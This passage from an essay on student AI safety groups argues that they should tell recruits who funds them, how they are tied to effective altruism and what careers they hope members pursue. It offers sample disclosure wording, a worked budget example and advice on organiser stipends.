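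The Columbia organiser's story fits this pattern. Three months after he got involved, he flew to San Francisco for an EA conference and a retreat, and he went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritised AI safety. Some months later he decided he had been "duped", and he eventually resigned. In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022), a student complains of organisers who introduced EA by reading from scripts and recorded private conversations in a contacts database without asking. The organisers were surprised that anyone minded. As a rule of thumb, the student proposes that organisers avoid any practice many people would find creepy if they knew about it.

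If a group doesn't disclose its ties, recruits may also hear worse stories from other people. When the same student first asked people at university about EA, they confidently replied that it was a scheme to trick members into signing away their future income.

However, late discovery doesn't always destroy trust. Gleiberman quotes a member who came to EA for its global health charities, took several years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped". If most recruits react like that, late discovery does a group little harm, and early disclosure might do more by putting people off. Nobody knows how common each reaction is, because people who leave seldom explain why, and those who publish long accounts of leaving are unusual.

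Jan Kulveit's experience suggests that people can feel this discomfort even when they agree with the cause. Kulveit, who later led a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, was happy to discover in 2016 that EA's core members cared most about the far future, because he found their reasoning sound. But he was uneasy that outsiders heard something different from what those members thought.

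### Honest reasoning

Money and friendship can change what people believe without their noticing. People can correct for an influence only if they know about it. So a group that wants its members to reason well should tell them who funds it and which opinions bring rewards.

There is good anecdotal evidence that people are socially rewarded for professing the group's views. At the retreat and later events, the Columbia organiser found that people warmed to him when he said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety. When he stopped saying so, he had to justify himself. *Bad Omens* says it's fine to offer free pizza for attending a discussion, but a group shouldn't make respect and friendship depend on saying that AI safety is a big deal.

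Similar worries exist in the professional field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* warns that funders and researchers share offices and social circles and may mistake groupthink for truth. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. That is one critic's opinion, and researchers may simply have found the work promising.

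The case for disclosure is weakest in assuming that people who know about an influence can correct for it. The Columbia organiser knew at the retreat that he shouldn't change his beliefs too much, but after hearing almost everyone there call AI safety the most important cause, he "couldn't help but be convinced". Knowing a funder's name also doesn't help a student judge how far to discount what they hear, and they may dismiss a sound argument because of who paid for the room. Disclosure probably works better if students also have time to read the critics, and if organisers ask new enthusiasts why they find AI safety convincing, as the Columbia post recommends.

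None of these posts and studies includes an experiment on disclosure, so they cannot show whether it helps recruits reason better or makes them trust a group more. An organisation that supports many groups could test this cheaply by randomly assigning half of its introductory fellowships to open with a plain statement of funders, ties and aims. Several months later, it could compare the two halves on who stayed, what they believed and how much they trusted the organisers.

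### Objections to disclosure

An AI safety group may have no commitment to EA. A reader of the 2024 survey pointed out that many people expect serious danger from AI within ten years, which is a reason to worry whatever one thinks about the far future. A group with no commitment to EA would be wrong to call itself part of EA, but its funders may still have ties to the movement. Transformer reports that the EA community is a small part of global health work but dominates the AI safety field, whose donors very often have strong ties to EA. A group can say both that it is not an EA group and that its money comes from a funder with roots in EA.

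One commenter on the Columbia post thought that AI safety should now have its own movement, partly so that it would not take over EA. Another objected to pushing out people who had come to AI safety through EA reasoning. If the two movements separated, AI safety groups would have weaker EA ties to disclose, but they would still have funders to disclose as long as the same donors supported them.

Disclosing EA ties can harm a group through guilt by association. An organiser in Cambridge recalled a freshers' fair where people at a table near the EA stall overheard about ten groups of three students calling EA a cult, out of perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed. Another commenter saw no reason to change course for "a few sarcastic teenagers". The count is too rough to show how common the view was, but a student who has heard the rumour may well avoid an AI safety group that mentions EA,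 even if its only connection is a grant. Leaving EA out does not protect the group for long, though, because the student may hear about the grant from someone less friendly, whose explanation is likely to be less accurate than the group's own.

Some people may also leave before they have heard the arguments. The Bath organiser worries most about this, since a group that announces its focus on AI could end up with only those who already agree. The organiser answers that people who would be put off leave anyway, after spending weeks on the course. In Elsey and Moss's follow-up survey of about 600 people, fielded from December 2023, 57% said they would probably still have joined EA if it had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time, while 32% thought it more likely that they would not have. The respondents had all joined, so the causes may matter even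 more to people who never did.

This objection also supports the informed-choice argument. If knowing about a group's ties and aims would change many students' decisions, those facts are relevant to the decision. An objector can reply that students would leave for bad reasons, such as a false rumour. That is a reason to explain the ties carefully, in a conversation where students can ask questions, but not to conceal them. Concealment also doesn't keep the people whom hard selling drives away. *Bad Omens* describes a student who raised criticisms at the first session of an EA course. The organisers thanked him but gave no satisfying answer, and they kept building on the claims he doubted.

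A final objection is that other student clubs, such as chess clubs, aren't expected to disclose their funders. A fair rule would apply to any club that takes substantial outside money, hopes to change its members' careers and has a name that reveals neither fact. Few chess clubs would meet those conditions, but some clubs with religious, political or commercial backers might, and they should disclose too. The Harvard organiser who defended lavish retreats compared them with corporate recruitment, but that comparison supports disclosure, because students at a company's recruiting dinner usually know which company is paying and that it hopes to hire them.

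## How a group can disclose its funders, ties and aims

An organiser can tell recruits in about a minute who funds the group, how it is connected to EA and what it hopes they will do. Preparing that explanation takes longer, because the organisers must first establish the facts and agree on when to share them. They have to settle most of this themselves, since no funder or university is known to require student groups to name their funders.

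### What funders and universities require

Groups funded by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) submit a budget, then an interim and a final report, and must tell CEA before they put the money to a different use. CEA must also approve at least one organiser, usually after an interview about EA and about running groups. On the approval form, *Funding Approved Organizer*, applicants tick off which common EA actions they have taken. Neither the form nor the published grant terms require groups to tell members where the money comes from.

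Kairos's forms are similar. In Kairos's *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, experienced organisers seeking money for spring 2026 gave their goals and a budget but made no promise about disclosure. The opening page of Kairos's *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* doesn't require disclosure either. The agreements that groups sign could still contain a disclosure clause, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Groups Resource Centre 2025*, a large collection of guidance for organisers, could include advice on disclosure.

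A funder could easily require groups to name it by adding a line to its application form. On the form for Open Philanthropy's *University Group Funding*, applicants promised to read CEA's advice on members' wellbeing and to adopt a code of conduct covering sexual misconduct at any overnight event, but they did not have to promise to name the funder.

The University of Cambridge's *Notes for the Guidance of University Clubs & Societies* (2024) require each registered society to send its constitution, a list of officers and its accounts to an official called the Junior Proctor every year. These yearly requirements don't include telling members who the donors are. The Junior Proctor can refuse a name that makes a society look like an official part of the university, but that rule protects the university's reputation and doesn't address a society's ties to an outside movement. Other universities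 have their own rules, which organisers should check.

### Establishing the facts

Seven facts cover most of what a recruit might want to know:

- **Direct funder:** who approved the group's budget. A fiscal sponsor such as BERI only handles the money, so naming it alone would mislead.
- **Original donor:** where the direct funder got the money.
- **Expenses:** the yearly total and what it buys.
- **Stipends:** whether anyone pays the organisers for their time.
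- **Shared organisers:** who also helps to run an EA group.
- **EA origins:** whether the group began as part of one.
- **Career aims:** what the organisers hope members will go on to do.

Organisers have usually already written down some of this information in the goals and budget they sent to their funder. They can compare that application with the group's website to check whether recruits and the funder are being told the same thing. For example, recruits are getting a different account if the application is about getting people into AI safety careers but the website is about interesting conversations.

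The original donor is the hardest fact to establish, because public records describe grants to intermediaries. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* reproduces a record of an Open Philanthropy grant of $886,285 in October 2024 for Kairos's advising, workshops and mentorship for AI safety groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, lists 2026 grants to BERI of $221,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $328,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. Those grants were for BERI's general support, so they do not show that Tallinn paid for any particular group's food. An organiser can ask Kairos where its money comes from and should then describe those donors as funders of Kairos, without claiming that they paid for a particular event.

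### What belongs on the website

The website has room for all seven facts, and a written statement keeps organisers consistent in what they say. But many recruits will never look at the website, so a group that publishes the facts only there may not have disclosed them to its recruits.

In August and September 2026, several groups' web pages were clearer about their aims than about their funding. On its home page, the Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, advertised an interest meeting with dinner and promised "clear pathways" to mentors and careers in AI alignment and policy. Stanford EA offered a career accelerator and a reading group with a weekly dinner. Neither home page named a funder, and Virginia's did not mention EA. On Imperial College Union's *Effective Altruism* page, the EA society at Imperial College London described its focus on careers and its AI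 safety reading group, so a student could see how EA and AI safety were connected.

A group that does not mention its funders or ties on one page is not necessarily hiding them. It may have little outside money, or it may explain its funding on another page or in person. In a copy from February 2026, the *About Us* page of the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) described the group's focus on catastrophic risks and its aim of bringing new people into the field, but did not mention effective altruism (EA). Elsewhere on the site, a committee member wrote that they had become concerned about extreme AI risks through the EA community. One member's history does not make OAISI an EA group, but it shows how a tie can appear on one page and not another.

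Sometimes a donor discloses funding that a group leaves off its own page. In September 2025, the *Our Mission* page of the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard explained the dangers of AI at some length but named no funder. Good Ventures had already posted its $1.17 million grant for the Harvard and MIT groups on its own website, but a recruit would find it there only by knowing which donor to look up.

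Two organizations offer better models. Effective Altruism New Zealand explains on its website that volunteers run many of its activities. It also discloses, without giving sums, that its operations manager and some local group leaders have received money from Effective Ventures, a charity that has taken in grants for CEA. The resource site AISafety.com is more specific. According to its *About us* page, it runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which covers one full-time salary, one part-time salary and costs such as web hosting. AISafety.com is not a student group, but a student group could copy its wording almost unchanged.

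### What belongs in the first email

Disclosure in an email reaches people before they have spent any time on the group. But students skim, and a paragraph on intermediary funders could easily put off someone who only wanted to hear about AI. The best compromise is probably one sentence that states the subject, the career aim and who is paying for the food, with a link to the full statement.

Organisers may worry that even a sentence about EA will deter applicants. *Branding AI Safety Groups*, a guide for organisers, reports a large increase in applications to groups that replaced EA-focused branding with AI safety branding. The guide recommends choosing an audience and designing for it, such as using dark colours and monospaced fonts for programmers or a plainer, more institutional look for law and policy students. It also warns organisers against hiding their intentions. In one of its examples,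 an EA city group advertised a technical course and got only a few applicants, all from its own membership. The guide attributes this to the lack of anything to appeal to a technical audience, and adds that the group shouldn't hide its involvement.

Leading with AI instead of EA is therefore a choice about which audience to attract, and a recruit who later reads the full statement has no reason to feel misled. Removing the EA tie from every page and conversation is different, because the recruit cannot learn about it from the group. The guide's evidence is mostly anecdotal, as its author acknowledges, and cannot show whether the extra applicants came because of the new subject matter or because EA was no longer named. A group with a large mailing list could measure how a sentence on EA affects applications by including it in a random half of its emails.

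Organisers do seem to accept that advertising should be open about the subject. At OASIS 3.0, a workshop for organisers of AI safety groups, about 15 people took part in a session with a vote on 21 claims about running a group. Three of the results bear on openness:

| Claim | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention extinction or catastrophic risks | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be "as truthful as possible", "including being ~doomy" | 3.5 | 8 |
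| It is fine to co-host socials or co-working sessions with the EA club | 3.5 | 9 |

The vote on truthfulness is hard to interpret because the claim combined two questions. Some organisers may have rejected it because they thought some true beliefs should stay out of outreach, while others may have had no wish to mislead anyone but disliked a gloomy tone. The votes don't distinguish these reasons, although the near-unanimous support for mentioning catastrophic risks suggests that tone was the problem for many. In the discussion, organisers agreed on being upfront about the risks and thought there was a lot of latitude in how to describe them.

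The vote on socials is not about disclosure either. Some organisers feared that EA would put off people curious about AI, or that AI would put off people curious about EA, while others saw benefits where the two clubs shared organisers. A group can hold its own socials and still tell people who else its organisers work with. None of the poll's 21 claims concerned funders, so it provides no evidence on whether organisers would name them.

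### What to say at the first meeting

At a meeting, people can ask questions, which makes it the best place to explain a tie that sounds odd in writing. It is also where an awkward explanation can do most harm. Chana Messinger, writing about the discomfort that EA recruiting methods can cause, drafted sample scripts for saying such things aloud, on condition that they are true:

- The introductory talk is a standard one that many groups use, because it covers the main ideas and caveats well.
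- The organisers would like to take notes on a conversation so that they don't repeat themselves, and they ask whether that's all right.
- The early dinners start with the less strange ideas, and later ones cover a wider range.
- The speaker is working on a particular project and looking for people who want to join it, so someone who finds that it isn't for them has learned something useful.

Under Messinger's "red face test", organisers don't have to disclose everything, but they should reconsider any practice they would be embarrassed to explain openly.

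The test is quick and catches a lot, but it depends on the organiser's own sense of shame. The organisers in *Bad Omens* who recorded private conversations were surprised that anyone minded, so they would presumably have passed. Asking a friend outside the group is safer. A student who hears the script about the dinners learns that stranger ideas come later, but not that one of them may be human extinction. None of the scripts mentions money, so a group would have to add something like "Kairos, a nonprofit that funds AI safety groups, paid for tonight's food. They hope some of you will end up working in the field, and so do we."

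### What belongs in an application

Students applying for a fellowship or retreat are considering giving up several evenings or a weekend, so the application form should include the full disclosure statement, along with who is paying for the event and how the organisers will choose participants. If places go to people who seem likely to take up AI safety careers, applicants should know that before they fill it in.

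Disclosing funding on an application form may lead applicants to say what they think the funder wants to hear. But those who guess the purpose may do that anyway, so hiding it only favours those who guess well. Organisers at OASIS generally favoured application forms that take at least 15 minutes, and a paragraph about funding would add less than a minute.

If the group passes information about members to other organisations, the form should ask their permission. Kairos's own form for organisers, for example, lets them choose whether to share their data for recruitment, analysis, both or neither. Kairos promises that the answer won't affect their application.

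### A worked example

Suppose an AI safety group has a budget of $7,500, made up of $6,000 from Kairos and $1,500 from student government. It spends the money like the typical group in Gertler's reply to the Washington Post. Student government pays for the books, and Kairos for the food, digital services and retreat. The group could write:

> We're an independent student group, supported by student government and outside partners. Join us for free dinner and a discussion about the future of AI!

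Every word of this is defensible, but most readers would guess that student government pays the larger share, when it pays a fifth. A full statement might read:

> We teach students about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and we hope some of you will choose careers reducing them. We will spend $7,500 this year. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports AI safety groups, gives us $6,000 for food, software and a retreat, and student government gives us $1,500 for books. Kairos gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded largely by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Separately from that budget, Kairos pays one of our organisers, a graduate student, for about 15 hours a week. The rest of us are volunteers. We grew out of the effective altruism (EA) club in 2023, and two of our five organisers still help run it. Coefficient Giving also has roots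 in the EA movement. We aren't an EA group ourselves, and you are welcome whatever you think of EA. We last updated this statement in September 2026.

| A recruit's question | Vague statement | Full statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Student government and unnamed partners | Kairos 80%, student government 20% |
| Whose money is it originally? | No answer | Largely Moskovitz and Tuna's, through Coefficient Giving |
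| What does it buy? | Dinner | Food, software, a retreat and books |
| Does anyone earn money from this? | No answer | One graduate organiser |
| Is this connected to EA? | No answer | By origin, two organisers and a funder |
| What do the organisers want from me? | A discussion | Possibly a change of career |

The full version is about 150 words long, and some organisers will want to name only Kairos, the one funder they deal with. That is reasonable in conversation. In writing, it is worth adding a sentence on who funds Kairos, because the name means little to a newcomer. A group that steers members towards jobs at Anthropic also has reason to mention that Moskovitz was an early investor in the company.

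### Organisers' pay

The sentence about the paid organiser is the most sensitive, because a stipend is one student's income and few people would want to announce theirs to classmates. But leaving the stipend out can hide most of the money. Open Philanthropy used to pay part-time graduate organisers at least $25 an hour. At that rate, 15 hours a week for 30 weeks comes to $11,250, one and a half times the invented group's budget. Counting the stipend would raise Kairos's share of the total from 80% to 92%.

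A sensible rule is to always say that a stipend exists and who funds it, and to let the recipient decide whether to disclose the exact amount. Publishing a total protects privacy only when it covers enough people. Open Philanthropy could publish one figure for all its organisers because there were so many, but in a group with one paid organiser the total is that person's pay. If there are two, each can work out the other's pay by subtracting their own. Small groups can give a range or, as in the example, the weekly hours. Anyone who knows the usual rate can estimate the pay from the hours, so the organiser should agree to that too.

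It also helps to explain that grants from CEA cover only the group's expenses. CEA reports that most groups receive its grants in an organiser's personal bank account, and a member who hears about this could mistake the money for a salary.

### Preparing organisers for questions

Recruits tend to ask whoever is nearest, so everyone who helps at a stall or leads a discussion, not only the president, should know who funds the group, whether anyone gets a stipend and how the group is connected to EA. They should learn the facts and answer in their own words. *Bad Omens* cites scripted answers among the things that put its author off. Before accepting a grant, organisers should also ask what they may say about it, so that they aren't left unsure whether they can disclose it, as one Harvard organiser was.

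In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers*, McCurdy (2022) told organisers to be "really honest" and to admit when they don't know something. McCurdy added that a bare "I don't know" is unsatisfying, so the organiser should offer to help look for the answer. A commenter thought organisers were already too humble, and that a newcomer who asks what EA thinks about biodiversity deserves a direct answer. McCurdy's advice does not deal with funders, but questions about money call for the same directness, as organisers can easily find out who funds them.

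McCurdy also described the group as "an opportunity, not a recruitment drive" and told organisers to accept that some people will leave. But the same post recommends spending the most time on people who are willing to plan their careers around EA, because their impact may be far greater. Both pieces of advice can be sincere, but a newcomer who hears only the first will misjudge what the organisers hope for. If a newcomer asks what the organisers want from them, an honest answer includes the hope that some members will plan their careers around EA.

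The post's advice to be very careful with journalists is sensible for students, who can't know what angle a reporter will take. But this caution can become a habit that carries over to conversations with recruits. Scott and Wall-Feng found the president of Harvard's EA group "friendly, but also guarded", and a recruit treated the same way might suspect that the group had something to hide.

### Keeping the statement current

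A group's funding arrangements can change before most of its students graduate. A statement that was accurate in 2024 could have gone out of date three times in 2025, with the handovers to CEA and Kairos and then Open Philanthropy's change of name. A January 2026 copy of Durham AI Safety's *Our Programs* page still used the name Open Philanthropy when suggesting where members might look for funding. This was a small slip, and it concerned funding for members rather than for the group.

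Revising the statement whenever anything changes is more accurate, but busy students forget, so organisers should at least revise it at the start of each term. They should also correct it immediately if the main funder changes or an organiser starts receiving a stipend. They should tell current members about such a change directly, since those members relied on the old statement when they joined and have little reason to reread it. New organisers should check the statement against the latest grant when they take over, while the people who applied for the money are still around to ask.
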